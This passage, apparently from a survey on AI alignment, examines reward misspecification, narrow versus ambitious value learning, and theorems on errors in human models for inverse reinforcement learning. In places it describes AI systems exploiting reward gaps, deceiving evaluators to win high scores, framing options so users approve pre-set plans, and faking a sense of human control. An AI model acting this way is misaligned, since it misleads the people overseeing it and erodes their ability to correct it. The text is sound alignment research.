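At first everyone gains, because the service was neglecting revenue and engagement. The true reward peaks at 20 and then falls. The last step raises the system's score by 0.14 but lowers the true reward by almost 2.

The damage in this example is limited because no value can drop below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that without such a floor, the damage can be unlimited. For any level of true reward, however low, a system that maximizes its incomplete reward will end up at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any choice of included attributes and any method of optimization.

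The theorem requires that people prefer more of every attribute and that the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level $u$, the set of achievable states with true reward of at least $u$ must be closed and bounded. Steeply diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources spent on revenue brings less and less value, are one way to meet this condition. Finally, the reward must stay fixed while the system optimizes it without limit.

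The theorem also covers only rewards that omit a feature altogether, and underweighting a feature can be much less harmful. The recommendation system does badly when its reward omits diversity and well-being, even though that reward is exact about the other half of what matters. If the designers had included both at half their proper weight, the system would have ended with a true reward of about 19 out of a possible 20.

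Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the loss. One is to have the system leave every omitted attribute as it is, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a list of what the reward omits. The other is to let people replace the reward as the system works, so that the reward always targets what they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this gives steady improvement if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and doesn't stop people from changing its reward.

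These conditions are less likely to hold as AI becomes more capable. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to expect a wrong objective to become more harmful as AI advances. People will use more capable systems where more is at stake, and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

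Employers face a similar problem, because no contract covers everything they want from a worker. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that gaps in a robot's reward are just as fundamental and don't merely reflect poor engineering. Workers fill the gaps in their contracts with their community's sense of right and wrong. Someone paid to move boxes quickly won't knock over a child to save a few seconds, though the contract doesn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI will need the same ability. Language models' sensible answers to ethical questions suggest that they already have much of it. If so, giving them an incomplete reward is less dangerous than the theorem implies, at least as long as training on that reward doesn't override what they have learned.

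### Mistakes regular enough to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that, past a certain point, better data and better learning move the learned reward further from what people want. Evaluators' mistakes are regular and easy to describe, so whatever best predicts their judgments will also predict their mistakes. For example, a good learner will pick up evaluators' fondness for long answers, which a crude one might miss. A system that searches for the highest score will then favour the cases that evaluators overrate most. Later experiments have measured how quickly this kind of over-optimization sets in.

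A system that can predict people's mistakes can correct for them only if it knows which of their regular habits are mistakes. Working that out is the easy goal inference problem again.

Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. An AI with a false belief about the world will sooner or later predict something wrongly, and training will correct it. But if its goal matches what people want in every training case and differs elsewhere, nothing in training exposes the error. Human judgments can't reliably solve this, because the AI can also get a high score by deceiving the evaluators. Yudkowsky therefore expects capabilities to carry over to new situations better than good goals do.

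Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did some vital task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but he thinks current methods would fail to meet even this very low standard. He doesn't demand perfect values, so the argument that an AI's values needn't be exact because people's own values vary doesn't answer him.

The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dispute, and InstructGPT's excessive hedging looks like a mild case of a learned error. The conclusion that maximizing such a reward would kill everyone requires much more. The AI has to be powerful enough to do it and has to pursue the evaluators' score, which Yudkowsky himself doubts training would make it do. There also has to be no second chance, and he argues there won't be, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. If he is right, revising the reward along the way, as Zhuang and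 Hadfield-Menell propose, fails when people need it most.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a more moderate version of this argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025. Like Leike, he worried about the time when developers can no longer follow what a model does. Until then, they can establish ground truth by reading the record of its behavior, and they can fix the problems they find. Once a model is smarter than its overseers, its faults may be too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger judged that models had not yet reached this point. Reviewers benefited from AI help with some records, but only because there was so much to read.

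On this view, the good behaviour of models up to 2025 is weak evidence about whether the hard version of the problem is solvable, because developers had only faced the easy one. Hubinger worries about faulty human judgment, but he is most concerned about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and a better human model wouldn't remove that incentive.

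A commenter answered that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. The commenter argued that AI has improved smoothly, so no single new model will be powerful enough to make a failure irreversible. Hubinger agreed that current efforts were working but expected the problem to get substantially harder. Another reply was that smooth progress can still be exponential, in which case each model improves on the last by a larger margin, and the lessons from one failure may not apply to the next model.

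## The case for learning narrow goals instead

Some researchers accept that human models will stay wrong and propose relying on them for less. An AI that books meetings, for example, doesn't need to know what its user wants out of life. If an AI learns only what people want in the situations where it works, its errors about their deeper values may never affect what it does.

### Two definitions

In a 2015 essay on Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI learns what a person prefers over the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. Its subgoals might be very different from the person's. At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person already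 has, such as fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. It may correct the person's errors, but only those they would recognize as errors.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning differently. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the learner uses human behaviour to infer an explicit utility function, a score that captures what people care about, which the AI then maximizes. *What is narrow value learning?* describes a learner that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that the behaviour will carry over to new circumstances.

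Christiano defines a narrow value learner by what it knows about the person, while Shah defines it by what it does. A system that copies a driver's steering without representing any goal fits Shah's definition but, as a commenter pointed out, apparently not Christiano's. Shah replied that both definitions describe the same thing, because an imitator good enough to work well in a domain would have to learn people's subgoals. Shah's definition is easier to test, since developers can watch what a system does but can't directly observe which goals it has attributed to someone.

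### What each learner must know

Suppose Maria asks an AI to schedule a meeting with a colleague on Tuesday. An AI that imitates her needs only records of how she has arranged meetings before. It will leave half an hour between meetings if she does, but it will also repeat any mistakes she makes, such as forgetting about time zones.

An AI that learns subgoals needs to learn that Maria wants the meeting on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. If she proposes an hour when her colleague will be asleep, it can suggest another time, because she would agree at once that she had made a mistake.

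An ambitious learner also needs to know why Maria wants the meeting and how much it matters compared with everything else in her life. It might conclude that she would be happier in another career, and so not book the meeting. To judge this correctly, it has to weigh her work against her family and her present against her future. Christiano observes that people answer such questions inconsistently, and doubts that there is always a single fact about what they want. The learner must also extend its answers to unfamiliar matters, such as new technologies and which creatures deserve moral concern.

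The imitator avoids the easy goal inference problem by copying everything people do, including their mistakes, so it never does better than they do. Learning from people's judgments raises that limit, as it did for the simulated robot's backflip. People can also use their judgments to train a machine for work they would rather not do, such as handling hot objects. The learner needs to model how evaluators judge the behaviour they see, but not how they would judge a plan to reorganize the economy.

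Evaluators' systematic errors remain in the range of behavior they judge. If they overrate long messages, the scheduling assistant will write long messages to Maria's colleagues. The narrow domain only limits how much harm these errors can do.

Shah says that nearly all research on learning preferences, including most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), has aimed at narrow value learning. Early IRL algorithms were designed to match a demonstration, not exceed it. Even an engineer who only wants to copy the demonstrated behavior may prefer IRL to direct imitation. A commenter under Shah's essay imagines a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and an AI that can predict the details of X but not of Y. Direct imitation produces X half the time and a botched attempt at Y the other half. IRL infers that X must earn a reasonable reward, since otherwise the person wouldn't do it,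 and sticks to X. This inference uses a human model, but the model only has to assume that people tend to find their regular choices acceptable.

### Errors that users can correct

In another Arbital essay, *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that systems focused on their users' short-term preferences can tolerate large errors in their understanding of people. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictures the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, and the user's answers will gradually move it closer to the centre.

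If this picture is right, the human model needs to be accurate about only a few things at the start, but those things matter a great deal. An AI that has learned to keep its user pleased may also ask what to do, but describe the options so that the user approves what it already planned to do. The user's answers would then stop correcting it.

Christiano acknowledges that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. The users have to be roughly as intellectually capable as the systems they oversee. Christiano thinks this may be realistic, because a user can get help from other AI systems, spend days on a decision that an AI makes in seconds, or delegate it to trusted people. The arrangement is meant to last, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

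The line between narrow and broad preferences is also unclear. A chess player may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for a research team and to live a fulfilling life. Each preference is broader than the one before, and Christiano says nobody knows at what point errors stop being harmless.

### How far narrow goals could reach

Christiano gives three reasons to think that narrow value learning could be enough even for systems much more powerful than a scheduling assistant, which might be safe only because it does so little.

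Some of the subgoals people already have are very general. They want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they use, to gain resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An AI could pursue these goals as ingeniously as it can and compete well against systems with other goals, while the resources it gained stayed under human control. It would have to learn a robust concept of control, but it wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict. As circumstances changed, it could gather new data and ask people again.

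This argument depends heavily on the AI having learned the right concept of control. If it learned the concept from evaluators' judgments, it may have learned what makes people feel in control. A clever system could then produce that feeling without giving people control, just as a content recommender sacrifices whatever its designers left out of its reward.

Christiano's second argument is that narrow learning could help people work out what they ultimately want. A person thinking through a hard question may lose track of an argument or overlook an option. An AI can correct such errors without knowing the person's deeper values, because the errors get in the way of what the person is immediately trying to do. The person could also have plenty of time, many advisers and automated tools. Narrow learning could then serve an ambitious goal, with the AI counting an outcome as valuable to the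 extent that the person would judge it valuable after all this deliberation.

A commenter under Shah's essay on ambitious value learning proposed something similar. The AI would first learn how people want to live while they figure out their values, and then learn the values from those lives. Shah answered that this still assumes a model of human error, in which people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most but might still be wrong. For example, people say they want to be free of manipulation, yet they might do better if they let an AI argue with them about their values. The commenter agreed that the assumption was false in their own case, and Shah added that a slightly wrong result might still lead to a great future.

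The third argument is bootstrapping. People with AI assistants can form and carry out much more sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals may be all they need. *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes an AI called Arthur that takes the actions its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Arthur could advise Hugh on those ratings, suggest how to define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor itself. Hugh's judgment would then improve as the systems he oversees become more capable. But if Arthur has learned one of Hugh's systematic errors, its advice may reinforce that error, and the successor will learn from an overseer with the same error.

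### Norms and roles in place of preferences

Shah has also suggested splitting the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research will keep making AI better at learning what to do, but catastrophes come from failures to learn what not to do. Children learn many prohibitions, such as not littering and not taking other people's things, long before anyone could state their ultimate values. An AI might learn such prohibitions too. If it sees a clean carpet in a house, it can infer that it shouldn't walk there in muddy shoes.

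These norms belong to groups, and they rule out some actions without picking a single best one. Shah therefore doesn't count norm learning as narrow value learning, but it would similarly leave people in charge of where the future goes. It is also attractive in practice because people do learn their society's norms, whereas nobody has shown that anyone can learn a person's values completely.

But norms developed among people with ordinary abilities. One commenter imagined a society in which anyone may say anything and people are encouraged to be interesting. Humans can follow that norm harmlessly, but a far more skilful AI might find words that take over a listener's attention completely. Shah agreed that this could happen and attributed it to the more general problem that powerful AI would change technology quickly and norms would have to keep up. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield likewise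 argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that AI should adapt to a society's changing norms, and that a fixed document such as a constitution is not enough.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning an AI with the standards of its role. The paper treats a single reward score as reasonable in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries. Outside such settings, people may be unable to compare two options, and their preferences change as they learn and reflect. A general-purpose assistant should therefore aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and may refuse to harm others.

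Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already works this way, although researchers describe it as learning preferences. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged how well an answer followed someone else's instructions, not what they wanted for themselves. This partly answers the complaint that nobody asked the customers. If the target is a standard of good assistance, a trained judge may know it better than the customer does, just as a teacher may know better than a student whether a tutor should hand over the answers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also allows such standards to override preferences in some circumstances.

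Learning a narrower target still requires a human model, because evaluators can misjudge whether an answer meets a standard just as they can misjudge which answer they prefer, and length can mislead them in both cases. Someone also has to choose the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave that choice to agreement among the people the standard affects. *Follow the Norm* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that an AI that answers moral questions well may start to treat norms as factors in a strategic calculation once it pursues a goal on its own.

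### Systems that avoid human models

A more radical proposal is to build powerful systems that know as little about people as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city and produces sensible-looking designs with good supporting evidence. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, the design may only look good to them. They compare this to a student preparing for a test by studying old tests, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

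Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. A detailed model of human psychology makes it easier for a faulty system to manipulate people. If a bug reverses the sign of the system's objective, an objective about abstract puzzles is safer than one about human welfare.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models is difficult. A transit system is for people, so even describing the task of designing one conveys something about them. A system that only proves theorems or designs tiny machines would need to know little about people, but it isn't obvious how its results could be used to bring about a good future. The audit also isn't fully independent just because the system knows little about people. If developers reject every design that looks wrong and adjust the system until one looks right, they may select designs that fool them, although Kumar and Garrabrant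 expect this pressure to be weaker without human models.

Shah, in a later discussion with Garrabrant, agreed that some tasks bring an AI closer than others to manipulating people, and favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But Shah saw little chance of success with almost no human modelling, partly because people would find it harder to oversee how such a system reasons. Pretraining has made the proposal harder to carry out, since the most capable general systems now start out with the knowledge of people that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep from them.

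### Plans that people can't recognize as improvements

Christiano himself objects that people will eventually want more than the narrow approach offers. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any person and carry out tasks in ways nobody would have thought of, which goes far beyond fixing errors that a user would recognize. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can accept the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up whatever benefits such designs could have offered.

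Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks narrow value learning is enough for AI that helps people, as opposed to AI that acts autonomously. *Four visions of transformative AI success* explains that it is fairly clear what a helper should try to do, but hard even to say what an autonomous AI should do. But Byrnes doubts that helpers will be enough. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, which governments often fund even though Byrnes considers it far too risky for its benefits. An AI that carries out the tasks people set would help with this research. To stop the research, an AI would have to persuade officials that they were wrong, and it could not learn the judgment to do so from the preferences that led them to fund it. Byrnes concludes that an AI able to do this would need something like ambitious value learning.

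Byrnes's objection to relying on obedient helpers is strong, but it doesn't show that an AI must do the persuading on its own initiative. Many people already oppose such research, and a narrow assistant could help them gather evidence and make their case. It could also help the other side, so the outcome would depend on who used it better. The objection is most convincing if one bad decision could cause a catastrophe before people accepted the better argument.

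Another difficulty, according to Shah, is that narrowness is a matter of degree. One system learns which food a person likes, while another learns the person's life goals and helps achieve them. Making a narrow learner behave well in every possible situation would amount to ambitious value learning plus a way of putting the result into practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant that switches between separate rewards for separate contexts only combines solutions to several narrow problems, and that a more general assistant will need a more general solution. Developers who keep widening what an assistant can do may therefore bring back the problem of ambitious value learning without deciding to take it on.

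### Inferring values from other values

If narrow systems will keep growing broader, it would help to know how much they can infer about people's other values from narrow data. De Font-Reaulx (2025) is optimistic in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People value many things for the sake of other things, so an AI could infer some of their values from others, much as IRL infers values from actions. For example, most people have never had to show how they feel about finding a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can guess that they would hate it because a scorpion threatens their health.

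De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. Each impact term measures how much $o$ changes the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine raises her expected value from −15 to −5, an impact of 10. If she rates the sore arm it causes at −1, being vaccinated is worth 9 to her.

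An IRL system that sees Miriam get the vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then keep offering her vaccines after she became immune, when another dose would have no impact except a sore arm. A system that recorded why she wanted the vaccine would stop offering it once she was immune. It could also infer that she would welcome other protection against the flu, even if it had never seen her choose any.

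The method should work best for catastrophes, because they damage almost everything people value. It helps less when two basic values conflict in a new situation, because the learner must then work out how strongly the person holds each one. The method also needs a good model of what people believe. If Miriam refused the vaccine because she thought it caused the flu, a learner that assumed she knew the facts might infer that she didn't mind being ill, and carry that error into everything else it inferred about her health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when it detects a false belief, as with someone who smokes only because they think smoking is harmless.

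## Does a nearly correct human model give a nearly correct reward?

Skalse and Abate warn that if even slight errors in a human model can badly distort the inferred reward, the problem may be "practically insurmountable". Some theorems suggest that slight errors can do this and others suggest that they can't, but the theorems make different assumptions.

### A worst case and a linear bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one theorem of each kind in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward by one or more numbers $\theta$, such as how much a person values reaching a goal. The learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the person's recorded actions most likely under its human model. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred $\theta$ and the true one, and the model error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence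 between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

The paper's discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any record of actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for that person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards.

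Their example amounts to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1, where a higher $\theta$ means that the person values higher settings. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but the person greatly overrates a tiny range of settings right next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes the person's overall choice probabilities, so the human model is almost perfect. The learner's estimate of $\theta$ is still very wrong, because the one setting it saw happens to fall inside that range.

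Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and their proof supports that view. They start with the recorded actions and then construct a hypothetical person whose quirks affect exactly those actions. A person who already had such quirks would rarely happen to show only them in the recorded actions.

Their encouraging theorem says that, on average over the records a person might produce,

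$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true reward, and $D$ is the model's divergence from the person, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared reward error.

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every situation and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downward at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere as the reward varies. With the true reward, the slightly wrong model's fit is worse than perfect by $D$. With plenty of data, the learner chooses the best-fitting reward, which fits at least as well as the true one but no better than perfectly, so the two fits differ by at most $D$. Since the fit worsens by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward, the squared distance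 between the two rewards is at most $2D/c$.

The bound is therefore weak when $c$ is small, which happens when behaviour depends little on the reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, if half of all evaluators prefer answer A and the learner believes that 51% do, its inferred reward difference is off by 0.04. If 99% prefer A and the learner believes that 98% do, it is off by 0.7. The same one-percentage-point error produces a much larger reward error in the second case because nearly everyone picks A whether it is much better or enormously better.

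Hong and colleagues found that strong log-concavity fails even in a grid of nine squares, although it often seems natural. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But suppose that in the grid, going up leads to two prizes, worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, and another direction leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up therefore leaves two separate ranges of $\theta$ plausible, and a small error in the human model could make the learner choose the wrong one.

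Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues also bounded $D$ for a human model with the wrong discount factor (how much a reward counts if it comes one step later). Suppose there are five actions and rewards of at most 1, and the model assumes a discount factor of 0.99 for someone whose real factor is 0.98. Their formula then gives an upper bound of 500 on $D$. This bound is correct, but even a model that used no information about the person and treated all five actions as equally likely would never have a divergence above about 1.6.

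### Tests in grids and a landing game

The practical case for optimism therefore depends more on experiments. Hong and colleagues began with gridworlds, in which a simulated agent moves from square to square. The agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of its moves slipped in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated by choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too much about the near future. The learner's model of these people allowed for neither bias, but in all three layouts a small error in the model led to a small error in the estimated value of the goal.

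Another experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. The pattern was the same for simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. The researchers started with a human model that assumed nearly perfect play and gradually mixed in more of the imitation program. As they did, the error in the inferred pad position fell, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

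This is useful evidence about real mistakes, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only a single number, and its human model moved directly toward the right answer because the researchers made each version by mixing in the behaviour they were trying to explain. A researcher who adds a finding from psychology to a model can't use the right answer as a guide in this way, and could fix one error while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled.

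### Errors that leave the goal intact

A learner doesn't need to get every number in the reward right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) aim to find exactly which errors about people are harmless, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters because real systems rarely find the best policy, and it ensures that any policy change that scores better under the inferred reward is also better under the true one.

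The Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard with any value of $\beta$, the number that measures how reliably a person chooses better actions. The formula multiplies $\beta$ by the value of each action, so someone with $\beta = 2$ who values two options at 1 and 0 behaves exactly like someone with $\beta = 1$ who values them at 2 and 0. A wrong $\beta$ therefore scales all the values by the same factor without changing their order. This is the only error in the Boltzmann model that the stricter standard allows.

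Many more kinds of behaviour meet the weaker standard. The person only has to take the best action more often than any other and every action at least occasionally. Someone who picks the best of five options 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula in general, but the learner still correctly treats their most frequent choice as their favourite. The same is true of an evaluator who judges poems reliably and tax advice badly, as long as they pick the better answer more often than not in both.

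This result strongly supports crude models because it needs no theory of why people make mistakes. It doesn't cover Alice, the procrastinator who cares about her paper but waits on most days, because her most frequent choice isn't her best one. It guarantees good policies only in the environment where the learner observed the person. It also requires a model that allows for mistakes. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner assumes people always act optimally, even the weaker standard allows no error.

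Neither standard allows any error in the discount factor or in the assumed dynamics (what the person expects each action to lead to). This holds for the Boltzmann model and nearly any other sensible human model. Economists' estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so real learners will almost certainly get the discount factor wrong.

### Why the discount factor matters

The discount factor determines which rewards produce the same behaviour. Choose any function $F$ that assigns a number to each state, and suppose a person moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. At a discount factor of 0.99, adding

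$$0.99\,F(s') - F(s)$$

to the reward for every move leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. Researchers call this potential shaping.

Suppose a woman can walk straight home or go through a park, and let $F$ be 1,000 in the park and 0 everywhere else. The addition adds 990 to her reward when she enters the park and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves. She leaves one step after she enters, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the loss to 990. The gain and loss cancel, and she has no reason to change her route.

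At a discount factor of 0.98, the cost of leaving counts as only 980, and going through the park comes out ahead by 10. The general version splits the addition into two parts:

$$0.99\,F(s') - F(s) = \big[\,0.98\,F(s') - F(s)\,\big] + 0.01\,F(s').$$

The part in brackets has no effect on behaviour at 0.98, but the remainder is a real reward of 0.01 times $F$ of the next state. When $F$ is 1,000, this adds 10 for each step into the park. If she actually prefers the direct route by 5, the remainder reverses her preference.

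Suppose her discount factor is 0.98 and the learner believes it is 0.99. Under the learner's model, a reward explains her walks equally well with or without this addition, so the learner could return either version. A better guess doesn't remove the problem, because an $F$ of 100,000 still leaves a spurious reward of 10 when the guess is off by only 0.0001.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate noted that they had counted any difference in the best policies, however small, as a failure. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question for later work.

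### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Answering this question requires a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Comparing their numerical values directly is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values without changing any preferences. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are also almost equal, yet they express opposite preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compare rewards using the STARC distance. The calculation first removes from each reward everything that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then scales what remains to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that treats all policies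 as equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from trusting the wrong reward.

With this measure, they proved that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. The learner therefore can't be sure of doing better than if it returned a reward of zero everywhere.

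The park example helps explain the figure. If $F$ is an enormous positive number in the park, the spurious reward outweighs everything else, and the inferred reward is maximized by visiting the park as often as possible. If $F$ is an enormous negative number, it is maximized by avoiding the park. Under the learner's model, both rewards explain the same walks perfectly, but their STARC distance is close to 1. The woman's true reward must therefore be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

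The same limit applies to errors about dynamics. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse the signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, someone would behave the same under either reward. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that is wrong about how slippery the floor is cannot determine which reward is right. According to the theorem, a mistake about a single action in a single state is enough to rule out a guarantee below 0.5.

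They also considered a human model whose action probabilities are always close to the person's but slightly wrong in an unspecified way. For the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, no guarantee below 1 is possible, so the inferred reward might be the exact opposite of the true one. For example, with $\beta = 1$, someone who values tea above coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore lead to inferring the wrong preference.

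A learner can't separate how much a person cares from how reliably they choose, because only the product of the two affects behaviour. Someone who hardly cares which drink they get may choose almost at random, and getting their preference backwards seems harmless. But a patient choosing between two treatments they don't understand may also choose almost at random, though a great deal depends on the choice. The learner would then be most likely to get the patient's preference backwards in the choices where the patient most needs help.

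Skalse and Abate also found that excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make any reward large without changing what it implies about the person's preferences.

### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate both have correct theorems about a nearly correct human model, and their assumptions explain the different conclusions.

The most important assumption is that only one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues assume this to separate reward ambiguity from errors in the human model. It excludes the park example, where every choice of $F$ gives a reward that fits equally well. Strong log-concavity also excludes the example, because changing $F$ has no effect on behaviour at the assumed discount factor. The probabilities are therefore flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound $2D/c$ is infinite. The linear bound doesn't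 contradict the 0.5 limit because it doesn't cover the cases that produce that limit.

Skalse and Abate argue that this assumption fails in most real cases, and criticize Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring reward errors by the distance between numbers. That objection is weaker against the experiments, where $\theta$ was the position of a landing pad or the value of a goal, so a small error in $\theta$ meant a small mistake.

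Skalse and Abate set a very demanding standard. A human model counts as robust only if it works for every possible true reward and every reward the learner might return, so one bad pair fails it even if almost all the others work. By contrast, Hong and colleagues ask about the average record from one person with one true reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, and suggest asking how likely a large error is when some rewards are more plausible than others.

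In practice, a learner has no particular reason to choose an $F$ of 1,000 over an $F$ of 0, and programmers usually design learners to prefer small or simple rewards. They also limit what the reward can depend on. In the gridworlds, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the learner could not infer a spurious reward for visiting a park. In an extreme example from Skalse and Abate, the learner knows that only one particular move earns any reward, so an error in the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

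But limiting the possible rewards helps only if the true reward is among them. This is a safe assumption when we know that a player wants to land on a pad and only need to learn where the pad is, but we can't make a short list of what a stranger might want from life with the same confidence. Good results with a crude human model may therefore depend on already knowing a lot about what people want, so they are better evidence for narrow value learning than for ambitious value learning.

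Learning from comparisons of finished answers avoids part of the difficulty, because the learner doesn't need to assume a discount factor or dynamics. This advantage shrinks when evaluators have to guess what an answer will lead to, because the learner then has to account for their beliefs. Nearly random choices remain a problem in either case.

### Simulated people with known biases

The theorems don't show which errors do the most damage in ordinary cases. Researchers usually study this by simulating people whose rewards and biases they choose.

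Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. The simulated people were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, were loss-averse, remembered only the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of several ways. When the learner treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A Boltzmann learner treats this as evidence that the larger reward isn't much better.

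Part of this result comes from the way Chan and colleagues scored the learner. Their score depends on how much probability the learner gives to the true reward, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. A learner that stays at its initial beliefs avoids this penalty because it is never confident. The result shows that a wrong human model makes a learner overconfident, but not how badly an assistant would then behave.

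In the same experiments, the learner often did much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. When people planned only a few steps ahead, the learner did better by assuming a similar kind of short-sightedness, that they discounted the future too steeply. So a human model may not need to be exact, but it does need to include the main way people go wrong.

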